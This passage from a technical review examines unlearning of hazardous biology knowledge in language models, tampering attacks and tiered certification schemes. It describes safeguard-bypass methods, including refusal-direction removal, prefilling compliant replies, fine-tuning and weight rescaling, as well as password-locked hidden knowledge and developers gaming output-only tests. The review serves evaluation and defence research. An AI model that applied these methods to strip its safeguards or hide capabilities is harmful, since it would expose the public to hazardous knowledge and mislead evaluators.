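| Unlearning | Accuracy on A after relearning B | Accuracy on B after relearning A |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 93% |
| Layered | 30% | 96% |

Layered RMU showed the same one-way barrier on Zephyr-7B. With SimNPO, the protection was weaker but more even between the two directions. A developer cannot choose which facts an attacker already has, so a one-way barrier protects only against attackers who lack the facts in the first part.

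The barrier was weaker when the attacker trained on ordinary text instead of multiple-choice questions. For layered RMU, switching to text raised accuracy on earlier parts by another 10 points on average after training on later ones, compared with five points for ordinary RMU. Without the layered models, the researchers would probably not have noticed how much stronger the text-based attack is.

Layered Unlearning's inventors say that it leaves the facts in the model, behind separate blocks. This is close to the case that Deeb and Roger expected their retraining test to miss, so the method's better scores are evidence that the facts are harder to recover, but not that they have been removed.

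### Stress tests of hardened refusals

Two larger studies in 2026 tested defences against tampering. They show how well hardening survives in general, but their scores are not comparable with recovery fractions because both studies measured whether a model refuses harmful requests rather than whether it had lost knowledge.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models in nine ways. Eight of the attacks fine-tuned the model, two of them on harmless data, and the ninth altered its internal representations. They tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's general ability by no more than 10%, because an attacker has little use for a model that complies with every request but writes nonsense.

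An automated grader scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing answer). Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened, including one with TAR. TAR lowered the highest score under attack by 0.12, but even before any attack, the TAR model's accuracy on a harder version of MMLU was about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

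Hossain and colleagues then trained their own hardened models, using seven defences on each of three base models. None withstood the full set of attacks. Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. A tuned version of one, Booster, reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Hardening may protect against a customer whose data contains a few harmful examples, even if it does not stop a determined attacker.

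Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether an attacker needs to fine-tune hardened models at all. They tested SEAM and the refusal version of TAR. SEAM trains the model so that weight changes that make it better at harmful answers also make it worse at everything else. An attacker who fine-tunes it on harmful text should end up with a broken model.

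Neither of the two attacks trains the model. One edits the weights to remove the direction in the activations that controls refusal, and the other starts the model's reply with a few compliant words. The edit was far more effective on the 8-billion-parameter models. On a standard set of harmful requests, it raised the share that SEAM's model answered from 0% to 96%, close to the 97% for a model with ordinary refusal training. SEAM's defence was not triggered because it depends on the attacker training the model.

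TAR's model held up better, answering 62% of the same requests and 26% of a second set, of which SEAM's model answered 73%. For a third set, the paper reports both 33% and 77% for TAR under what it describes as the same attack. All these rates count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked, which overstates the success of a single attempt. With only ten variants, chosen in advance using separate requests, the attack kept about 85% of its success on average.

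### Attack strength on hardened models

Hardening a model makes it even less plausible that attacks have a fixed order of strength. Fine-tuning was usually among the strongest attacks on ordinary unlearned models, so an evaluator might assume that if it failed, weaker attacks would fail too. That inference is unreliable for a model trained to resist fine-tuning, because the defence can stop fine-tuning while an attack that takes less effort still works almost as well as before.

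No single fine-tuning attack in TamperBench was the strongest against every model. The most effective one, which taught the model to respond to a jailbreak prompt, scored highest on 14 of the 21 models. An evaluator who ran only that attack would have underestimated the risk for the other seven.

These findings do not prove that removing a direction would also recover the knowledge TAR unlearned. In the replication on six unlearned models, removing the refusal direction from the hardened RMU variant stopped its refusals but did not restore its knowledge of biology. Testing TAR's unlearning this way would require a direction computed from the effect of that unlearning. A low score after fine-tuning does not make such a test unnecessary.

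### Filtering the pretraining data

All the methods described so far start with a model that has learned the hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues instead removed that material from the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

Their pipeline filters training documents in two stages. The first stage checks each document for key terms from a list that a Llama model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. More than 90% of all documents had fewer than two of these terms and passed. In the second stage, a small language model checks the remaining documents and keeps those that use the terms harmlessly. The researchers trained this classifier on about 198,000 documents, some labelled by experts.

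The strong filter skips the second stage and removes every document with two or more terms, which is 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The weak filter does the same for most of pretraining, but in a final phase with more scientific text it uses the classifier and removes 5.0% of documents instead of 9.4%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the models showed no loss of ability outside biology.

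O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for two passes over the WMDP forget set, about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens in total. The models resisted substantially throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much training as comparison models hardened with circuit breaking (called RR in Che and colleagues' experiments).

Resistance to the attack does not show that the models are unable to learn the subject. The attack used only about one token for every 1,800 in pretraining and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good data would be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, though the attacker in their experiment already had the dataset.

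Fine-tuning on WikiText gave an even clearer result. It did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking in unfiltered models. The filtered models provide the control that most experiments with unrelated data lacked. Since models that never learned hazardous biology gained no measurable knowledge of it from Wikipedia articles, other models that regain this knowledge after such fine-tuning must be recovering what they had already learned.

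The researchers also tried training models on falsified versions of the hazardous papers, hoping that false beliefs would be harder to dislodge than ignorance. This was not convincingly better than filtering, and it often raised scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that even false papers taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

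A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even then, so the two defences complement each other.

An attacker could defeat the combination by fine-tuning the model and also supplying the abstracts, an attack that no model in the study resisted. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right paper can also read it, which limits what the model adds. This argument is more reassuring for single facts than for work that requires combining many papers, which they did not test.

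The evidence comes from small models that scored just over 50% on WMDP-Bio without filtering, and the researchers tested only factual knowledge. Filtering seems less useful against general tendencies. Models that other researchers trained on data without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can be rude without precise knowledge, but needs details found in only a few documents to describe a laboratory method.

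### Filtering individual tokens

Removing whole documents from training data discards harmless text and may miss a dangerous sentence in an ordinary article. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving general biology, in models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

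A classifier marks the medical tokens in each document. In loss masking, the model still reads these tokens as context but is not trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each one with a placeholder, so the model never sees the medical content that the classifier catches.

Rathi and Radford express the effect as an equivalent loss of training compute. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal left the model as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

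They then compared filtering with RMU. An attacker fine-tuned each protected model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. The table shows how much text this took at 1.8 billion parameters, relative to RMU:

| Protection | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Token removal | 13 |

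The gap between RMU and filtering widened with scale. As models grew, undoing each method took fewer tokens relative to pretraining, but the decline was steepest for RMU. If this trend continues, results on small models will understate the gap on larger ones. Filtering also becomes easier to undo, relative to pretraining, as models grow, even though it hides more to begin with.

Document filtering's small lead over RMU seems to conflict with O'Brien and colleagues' results. The experiments differ in subject, unlearning method and measure of success, so the figures need not agree. The table also uses a demanding target. The RMU model's error fell steeply as soon as fine-tuning began, while the filtered models' error fell gradually. An attacker who needs only partial recovery would therefore gain more from attacking RMU than the table suggests.

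Rathi and Radford found that a model made ignorant of medicine by token removal can still learn to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, it refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model did worse and refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

### Removable experts and fresh students

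Filtering has to happen before pretraining, and it leaves approved virologists without a capable model unless the developer trains a second one. Removable experts, proposed in 2026, would produce both models in a single run. During pretraining, the hazardous material would go mainly into designated parts of the network, called experts. The developer would keep these experts for approved users and delete them from the public version.

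Related methods that confine a subject to one part of a network may also tolerate imperfect labels better. Rathi and Radford explain that such a model can in principle learn to recognise relevant text that the labels missed. But if the rest of the network has also learned some of the subject, fine-tuning could recover it after that part is deleted, so the public version needs to be tested with the same attacks as an unlearned model.

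Distillation is another option for a developer whose model has already learned the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of an unlearned model. The new network reuses no old weights that could still contain the unwanted knowledge, and it can match a model trained only on harmless data. Results were weak when the new network started from weights that already contained that knowledge. Starting from random weights takes more compute than unlearning, because the network has to relearn everything else.

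### A yardstick for the cost of relearning

A model trained on filtered data provides the baseline that Deeb and Roger found missing from claims about the speed of relearning. It has the same design and general training as the original model but was not trained on the material in question. The original model cannot serve as this baseline because it has already learned that material, and an untrained network would also have to learn language.

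Let *N* be the number of tokens a model needs to reach a chosen score on the unlearned subject. The relative cost of relearning is

$$Q=\frac{N_{\text{unlearned}}}{N_{\text{filtered}}}$$

A *Q* of 1 means that relearning the subject takes as much work as learning it for the first time, while a *Q* close to 0 means that relearning mostly recovers knowledge still in the model. Compared with token removal, Rathi and Radford's RMU model has a *Q* of 1/13, or about 0.08, so an attacker needed only a small part of the work it would take to teach the model medicine from scratch.

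The result depends on the filtered model used for comparison. For the same RMU model, *Q* is about 0.33 compared with loss masking and 0.67 compared with document filtering. Document filtering lets some medical text through, so that model starts with some medical knowledge, which makes RMU look better. Token removal produces a model closer to complete ignorance, but its placeholders leave gaps in the training text, which might make the subject slightly harder to learn later. Evaluators should therefore report how strictly the comparison model was filtered.

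A high *Q* does not prove that knowledge was removed, although a low *Q* is good evidence that it was suppressed. TAR slowed some fine-tuning by making the first steps unstable, and a defence like that could push *Q* above 1 while the knowledge stayed in the weights. The networks trained on an artificial grammar also relearned some rules more slowly than new networks learned them. Orthogonalization and pruning may expose knowledge that slow training would not reveal.

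Few evaluators could afford to train a large filtered model, because it costs as much as any other pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered models together with the unfiltered one, so researchers can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model, attack the result, and compare it with a model of the same design that never learned the material.

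## Certification by level of attacker access

A developer could try to certify an unlearned model in two ways. A mathematical certificate bounds how much the model can differ from one retrained without the data and, where it holds, covers even attacks nobody has invented yet. A test certificate certifies only that named attacks, within a named budget, failed to recover the knowledge.

### Mathematical certificates

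Chance plays a part in training, for instance through the order of the texts, so unlearning and retraining can each end in many different models. The standard definition, which Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) use in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, compares how probable the outcomes are. Let *U* be the unlearned model and *R* the retrained one. The method has an (ε, δ) certificate if, for every set *S* of possible models,

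$$\Pr[U\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R\in S]+\delta$$

and the same holds with *U* and *R* exchanged.

Because *S* can be any set, it can be the set of models on which some attack succeeds. Suppose the attack works on 20% of retrained models. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, it works on at most 1.105 × 20% + 0.1% = 22.2% of unlearned models. The attack could be a prompt, a fine-tuning run or an edit to the weights, since all of them start from the same model, so such a certificate would hold regardless of the attacker's level of access.

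Large language models have no such certificate. Most proofs need a convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and a language model's loss is not convex. Yang and Yeung (2026) note in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* that the guarantees do not apply to language models in which training changes all the weights. Strict certificates also reduce accuracy. In the theory that Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) use in *Governing AI Forgetting*, the bound on the damage to the model doubles when ε halves, and quadruples when the share of deleted data doubles.

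Sarmasarkar and colleagues built an auditor that can refute a claimed ε. It trains and unlearns a model many times, each time choosing at random which batches of data to include and then delete. If it can guess those batches from the unlearned model better than the claimed ε allows, the claim is false. The researchers tested it on an image dataset and on Shakespeare's text. It did not refute the claimed ε for methods that came with proofs. For methods without proofs, such as gradient ascent on the forget set, it often showed that ε was at least 50 to 60. Since *e*<sup>50</sup> is about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>, a certificate with that value guarantees practically nothing. The audit requires many full training runs, which would take far too much compute for a large language model.

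A proof also describes an exact calculation, but a company releases a file of rounded numbers. *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on the file itself, which returns either "certified" or "inconclusive". For some simple models, the loss curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least μ. If its slope at the released weights is at most *g*, those weights lie within *g*/μ of the retrained ones. With *g* = 0.02 and μ = 0.5, the distance is at most 0.04. The check against retraining covers only a simple final layer on top of a frozen model, so the certificate does not cover anything the frozen layers retained from the deleted data.

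A less demanding approach is to compare the unlearned and retrained models only through measurements that an attacker might use. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) calls these measurements "readout functions" and describes them as more practical for complex models. The certificate then depends on which measurements are listed, much as a certificate based on testing depends on which attacks were tried.

Even a proof of unlearning for a whole language model would not establish that the model lacks hazardous knowledge. The proof would compare the model with one retrained without the forget set, which is only a sample of the texts on hazardous biology. If the retrained model had learned the same virology from other texts, the unlearned model could retain it and still meet the terms of a perfect certificate.

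### Information and the speed of an attack

For published weights, a certificate should also bound how much fine-tuning the model can withstand. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define this kind of certificate as

$$B(\gamma(\theta))\;\le\;\inf_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\tau_a(\theta)$$

θ is the released weights, γ is something the evaluator measures in them, and *B* is the number of training updates the certificate guarantees. The right-hand side is the number of updates that the fastest attack in the family 𝒜 needs to reach a chosen loss. A certificate is "attack-relative" if 𝒜 contains a single attack, and "robust" if it holds for every attack in a larger family.

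Deeb and Roger define removal as zero mutual information between the weights and the facts. Rosati and colleagues prove that mutual information alone cannot provide the guarantee, because an attacker can rewrite the weights so that the model behaves exactly as before but learns faster.

Suppose a model uses two weights, *a* and *b*, only through their product. The pairs (1, 1) and (8, 1/8) both give 1, so the two models behave identically. One step of gradient descent changes the product in proportion to *a*² + *b*², which is 2 for the first pair and about 64 for the second, so the second model changes about 32 times as fast. In this example, the attacker could get the same effect by taking larger steps. A language model contains many such products in its attention layers, and rescaling them takes one pass over the weights, without data or training.

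Rosati and colleagues tried this on O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models, fine-tuning them on WMDP-Bio for 293 updates. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Rescaling factor | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Strongly filtered | None | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strongly filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

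Rescaling let the filtered model learn its training data as well as the unfiltered one, and it could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. The researchers conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance to tampering once one accounts for rescaling.

The evidence doesn't fully support that claim. On held-out data, the rescaled filtered model was still six points behind an unfiltered model that had not been rescaled, though three runs are too few to be sure of a gap that size. Some of the gains may also come from test-taking tricks. The experiment does show that the number of updates an attack needs depends on more than what the model knows. The relative cost of relearning, *Q*, should therefore use the fastest attack found for each of the two models.

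### Tests that can end in "uncertified"

Yang and Yeung developed a test certificate for small language models. In 45 combinations of model and random seed, they taught the models invented facts, made them unlearn some, and trained reference models that had never seen those facts. The certificate passed at least one unlearned version in 15 combinations and returned "uncertified" in the other 30.

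A certificate needs this third answer because a test can be too small to reject any model. Yang and Yeung compare a model's errors on the forgotten facts with its errors on facts it never saw. With four facts of each kind, there are 70 ways to rank them, so even the ranking that is strongest evidence against a model has a 1/70, or 1.4%, probability of occurring by chance. With 20 candidate models, the significance threshold was 0.25%, so the test could not reject any model, and all 820 candidates passed. With 16 unseen facts instead of four, it rejected 498 of them.

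Pass marks can also be wrong. Yang and Yeung first set fixed limits, but reference models that had never seen the facts met them in only 1 of 45 cases. They then set the limits relative to the reference models, allowing for how much those models varied when retrained.

The certificate does not protect against a dishonest developer. Yang and Yeung took models that still knew the facts and lowered the probability of the correct answers at the output. In 12 of the 45 cases, the result passed every test that relied on outputs alone. They say detecting this would require fine-tuning or access to the weights, and they limit their claims to unlearning methods that were not designed specifically to pass the test.

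Evidence computed by the developer has the same weakness. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) want providers to show users that a deletion took place by comparing the probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to the user's text. If an unlearning method leaves too small a difference, they train the model to widen it, so a large difference is no longer strong evidence of removal. Their system then drafts answers with the original model and rejects drafts that contain deleted material. The original model stays in service with nothing removed, and the protection lasts only while the provider controls that model.

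### From deployment to a list of attacks

Without a mathematical certificate, a developer has to rely on tests and decide which attacks to include. The argument for tiers assumes that the way a model is deployed determines what access an attacker has. If a company offers a model through a chat window, for example, its customers can only send prompts. That limit no longer holds if someone steals the weights or the company later releases them.

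The next premise, that access determines which attacks are possible, is only partly true. Attackers cannot delete weights they cannot reach, but their level of access restricts them only when they use an attack, and they can prepare it without that limit. Access also does not determine an attacker's budget, since a student and a well-funded laboratory may use the same chat window.

If both premises hold, a certificate only needs to cover attacks that are possible under the planned deployment, including those prepared elsewhere. This conclusion is about the danger the model poses, not whether the knowledge is gone, so a hosted model could be certified even if its weights still contained every hazardous fact.

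Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) come close to such a scheme in their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. For each threat, they list the access an attacker needs and how deep the forgetting must go. They consider suppressing outputs good enough against users who try to extract copyrighted text. For hazardous knowledge, where attackers may have anything from a chat window to the full weights, they require true forgetting, and they find no method that achieves it. Certification tiers would split this last category, because a hosted model and one with published weights face different attackers. The survey also groups relearning with attacks that require only knowledge of a model's design, although relearning requires the ability to train the model.

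Shankar and colleagues say the field still lacks a standard classification of attackers. Regulators are interested in unlearning, mainly for personal data. Lin and colleagues report that European data protection authorities can inspect AI systems and impose penalties, and that the European Data Protection Board is looking into unlearning. They also model such inspections, but grade unlearning by ε rather than by the attacker's access. The tiers proposed here are inferred from the attack experiments and don't come from any regulator or standards body.

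### Three tiers

| | Prompts only | Fine-tuning through a provider | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests** | Rewordings, adapted prompt search, long conversations with expert red teamers | The prompt tests, repeated after fine-tuning on everyday data, related data and data in question format | The tests for the other tiers, plus orthogonalization, pruning, rounding and rescaling, alone and combined |
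| **Budget** | Hours of expert work and number of queries | The most data and training a customer can buy, including through several accounts | Tokens and computing power, up to the cost of teaching a filtered model the subject |
| **Yardstick** | A filtered model given the same prompts | A filtered model after the same fine-tuning | The filtered model's cost of learning the subject |
| **Pass mark** | At most 5 points above the filtered model | At most 5 points above it on held-out facts | *Q* near 1, and at most 5 points above it after attacks without training |

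In the prompt tier, evaluators should have the model's weights even though attackers do not, because searching for prompts is much faster with them. Evaluators should score written answers as well as multiple-choice letters. The red teamers should know biology, unlike those who attacked RMU for Scale AI.

In the service tier, evaluators test the whole service. If the provider repeats the unlearning after each customer's training, evaluators attack the final model. Testing on held-out facts, as Deeb and Roger did, matters because customers may train the model on their own biology data.

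No model can pass a weights-tier test that sets no limit on the attacker's training, because enough training would teach the subject even to a model whose original training data excluded it. A certificate for this tier can therefore state only that an attacker gains little by starting from the certified model instead of one that never learned the material.

The five-point limit is a placeholder, and a small test cannot measure the gap between two models precisely enough to apply it. Suppose both models score about 35% on the 868 WMDP-Bio questions that are hard to guess. If the two scores are treated as independent, the margin of error on their difference is about ±4.5 points. An evaluator could then be confident that the true gap was below five points only if the measured gap was under half a point. Comparing the models question by question would narrow the margin. With the 43 questions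 that the human red teamers used, the margin could reach ±21 points, and the evaluator should report the result as "uncertified".

A comparison with a filtered model is also not enough on its own. If a customer's budget is large enough to teach virology to the filtered model, both models are dangerous and the unlearned one still passes. Each tier therefore also needs an absolute ceiling on the score. This ceiling cannot be set from WMDP-Bio scores alone, because it depends on how much a model with a given score would help an attacker.

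In Lin and colleagues' model, a regulator gets better value by announcing how intensively it will inspect than by keeping this secret. That is an argument for publishing the budget of each tier. But the prompts and held-out facts should stay secret, because a developer could train against them.

### The precedent of the Common Criteria

Security evaluators already grade certificates by the strength of the attacker a product can resist. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying IT products, they try to break the product and judge what "attack potential" it resists, from basic to high. They rate an attack by the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and opportunity to access it that the attacker needs.

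Attack potential mostly corresponds to the attacker's budget within an access tier. A full certificate for an unlearned model would state both the attacker's access and strength, for example "prompts only, moderate attack potential". The Common Criteria also support giving evaluators more access than attackers have, since evaluators at higher assurance levels study a product's design and source code.

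Smart card evaluators rate the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of using it, and evaluators of unlearning need to do the same. An expert may spend weeks finding a prompt that anyone can then copy in seconds, so the effort of using a prompt is a better measure of the eventual threat than the effort of finding it.

The comparison with smart cards is too favorable to unlearning in one respect, because smart card evaluators draw on decades of known attacks, whereas most attacks on unlearned language models date from 2023 or later. Passing an evaluation is weaker evidence of security while researchers are still finding new attacks quickly.

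### An RMU model, an input filter and a filtered-data model

The ECO method, from *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), shows most clearly why the tier matters. ECO leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier checks each prompt first, and if it flags the prompt as falling within the forbidden subject, ECO adds noise to the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens at the model's input. The noise changes only the first number in each list. The developer sets its strength by trial, so that the model's answers resemble those of a model that never learned the subject.

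Liu and colleagues assume that users of a model protected by ECO can see its outputs and token probabilities but never its weights. They tuned ECO's noise on 100 synthetic questions. On Zephyr-7B, ECO lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.2% to 24.7% and left the MMLU score at 58.9%. The same noise setting lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 76.5% to 23.2% on DeepSeek-V2-Chat, which has 236 billion parameters.

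Published results give the following verdicts for ECO, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B and O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model:

| Model | Prompts only | Fine-tuning through a provider | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Fail | Fail, unless the provider repeats the unlearning | Fail |
| ECO | Uncertified | Uncertified | Fail |
| Filtered data | Probable pass | Pass on unrelated text, uncertified on biology | Uncertified |

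RMU fails in the prompt tier because both human red teamers and an adapted prompt search recovered knowledge from it. Standard prompt attacks alone could have missed most of that knowledge. In the service tier, fine-tuning on everyday customer data undoes most of the unlearning. If the provider then unlearned each copy again, the model would return to its prompt-tier result and still fail. In the weights tier, orthogonalization recovers all of the unlearned knowledge.

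ECO had a lower score than RMU before any attack and did no measurable harm to general ability, but a certificate depends on scores after an attack. Liu and colleagues report that their classifiers also caught jailbreak prompts, though not prompts from someone searching for the classifier's weak spots. Łucki and colleagues argue that ECO only moves the problem from the language model to the much smaller classifier. They expect altered spelling would get past one version, and known attacks on text classifiers might get past the other, but they ran no experiments. Yang and Yeung tested a similar device, which sent any input mentioning a forgotten subject to a model that lacked the knowledge. Their test rejected it in 35 of 45 cases.

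The service tier adds a risk for ECO, because a customer could train a copy of the model to answer questions in a form that the classifier does not recognise. The weights tier needs no test, because ECO leaves the original model's weights unchanged. Anyone who downloads them can leave out the classifier, so the recovery fraction is 1 by construction.

Łucki and colleagues do not count ECO as unlearning, because it leaves the knowledge in the model. Tiered certification does not depend on whether they are right. If ECO withstood a thorough prompt search, it would deserve a certificate for hosted use, but not for release of the weights.

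The filtered model has the opposite profile. It should pass in the prompt tier because it never learned most of the material, though it can still use facts supplied in the prompt. Fine-tuning on WikiText did not raise its biology scores. The weights tier is harder to judge. *Q* is measured against a filtered model, so this model's *Q* is 1 by definition and it can fail only by exceeding the absolute ceiling. O'Brien and colleagues found substantial resistance over 10,000 steps, but Rosati and colleagues reached 54% on held-out data in 293 updates after rescaling. How much of that 54% reflects knowledge of biology will remain unknown until someone repeats the rescaled attack with the answer choices hidden.

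### Objections to tiers

The most obvious objection to certifying by access level is that weights can leave the developer's control. The developer can run the weights-tier tests before a planned release, but withdrawing a certificate after a theft does not bring the weights back. If the chance of theft is 2% a year, it is almost 10% over five years, which is too much to ignore if the stolen model would help someone build a weapon. A certificate for a hosted model should therefore also report its weights-tier result, even if that result is a fail, so that the developer can match its security to what a thief would gain. This reduces the risk, but what remains may be a good reason to filter the most dangerous knowledge out of the training data from the start.

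Attack prompts found using an open-weight model may also work on a hosted model. This possibility weakens a prompt-tier certification if evaluators used only a chat window, but much less if they searched for prompts using the hosted model's own weights. With equal effort, an attacker who has a similar open model should usually do worse than an evaluator who has the real one. The risk is greatest when the developer has already published a close relative of the hosted model, so the evaluator should search on that model too. There is little evidence on how well prompts transfer between models, and no evaluator can match the combined effort of all future attackers.

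Failed attacks give only a lower bound on the risk. Che and colleagues point out that nobody can search all possible inputs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such as Zephyr's, allows about 10<sup>90</sup> strings of 20 tokens. A certificate based on testing therefore cannot provide a mathematical guarantee, however many attacks fail.

An evaluator can still make a failed attack more informative by also running it on a model known to contain hidden knowledge, as Deeb and Roger did with birthdays confined to the first half of a model's layers. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the certified model is little evidence that the knowledge is gone. The certificate should also list the attacks it doesn't cover, and it should expire, because attacks improve. Xiao and colleagues tested their defence against relearning but not against jailbreaks or rounding of the weights, and they warn that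 practitioners may trust unlearning as a complete guarantee of safety. A certificate based on their results would cover only fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger describe a harder case, in which a model gives hazardous answers only in response to a secret password. A password of 20 random letters and digits has about 7 × 10<sup>35</sup> possible values, so no prompt search would find it. The developer might have an honest reason for the password, such as serving approved virologists and the public from the same weights.

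For now, fine-tuning would probably expose a model whose knowledge is only suppressed, since hardly any method has kept knowledge hidden through determined fine-tuning without ruining the model. Suppression will become harder to detect as defences improve, because a technique that made it survive any fine-tuning would also defeat the retraining test.

More attacks would not solve this, so evaluators have to examine how the developer made the model. They could repeat the unlearning from the original weights with the developer's code and compare the results. Zhao and colleagues also mention cryptographic proofs that a developer ran a particular computation, though these would not show whether the procedure removed anything. Neither option would detect a password that the developer planted before the unlearning began, so evaluators would also need the earlier training records.

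The last objection is that ordinary customers void a certificate whenever they fine-tune, since training on everyday data can accidentally restore unlearned knowledge. Zhao and colleagues' own certificates cover only the exact file released, so any changed version needs certifying again. By that standard, a copy loses its certificate when someone fine-tunes it or rounds its weights to save memory.

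The service tier certifies a procedure because certifying every copy separately would be slow. The provider commits to limits on fine-tuning, any repeat of unlearning afterwards, and tests on a random sample of the copies. If 60 randomly chosen copies all pass, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of copies would fail. This covers accidental failures, but malicious customers don't cause failures at random, so the evaluator also has to attack the service deliberately.

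### Testing one tier above deployment

Che and colleagues recommend testing language models with attacks that go beyond what the deployment allows, just as engineers design buildings to carry several times the expected load. Developers have sometimes left out attacks that the deployment would allow. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering attacks, although the company was about to publish the weights.

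Under a one-tier margin, a hosted model would have to pass the service tier, and a model with a fine-tuning service would have to pass the weights tier. The best evidence for this margin is that fine-tuning on biology did at least as well as prompt attacks on nearly all of Che and colleagues' 65 models. A model that withstands the higher tier therefore probably has some protection against untried prompts.

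Levels of attacker access, unlike loads on a building, do not lie on a single scale. A floor that holds ten tonnes also holds one, but a model trained to withstand fine-tuning may still fail against a prompt, as the first published TAR model did when Qi and colleagues used a chat template. Each tier therefore needs its own tests, though tests from the tier above can supplement them.

A strict one-tier rule would also reject protections that work. ECO could never support a fine-tuning service under this rule, because its design fails the weights tier however well its classifier performs. Nearly all the unlearning methods tested so far would also fail. If the alternative is a hosted model with weaker protection or none, enforcing the rule would make users less safe.

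It makes more sense to require the test one tier up without requiring a pass. If the model fails, the developer learns that the knowledge is still in the model and that safety depends on controlling access. The evaluator could then search longer for prompts that recover the knowledge and set an earlier expiry date for the certificate, and the developer could secure the weights more tightly. A pass would justify a certificate that stays valid for longer.

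Released weights already give attackers the highest level of access, so the evaluator's margin has to come from a larger training budget. If the developer expects attackers to train on 30 million tokens, the evaluator can train on 300 million. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens to attack their own filtered models. Even an attack ten times as large would take only about a week on the same two graphics processors, so the computing required is not a good reason to leave out the margin.
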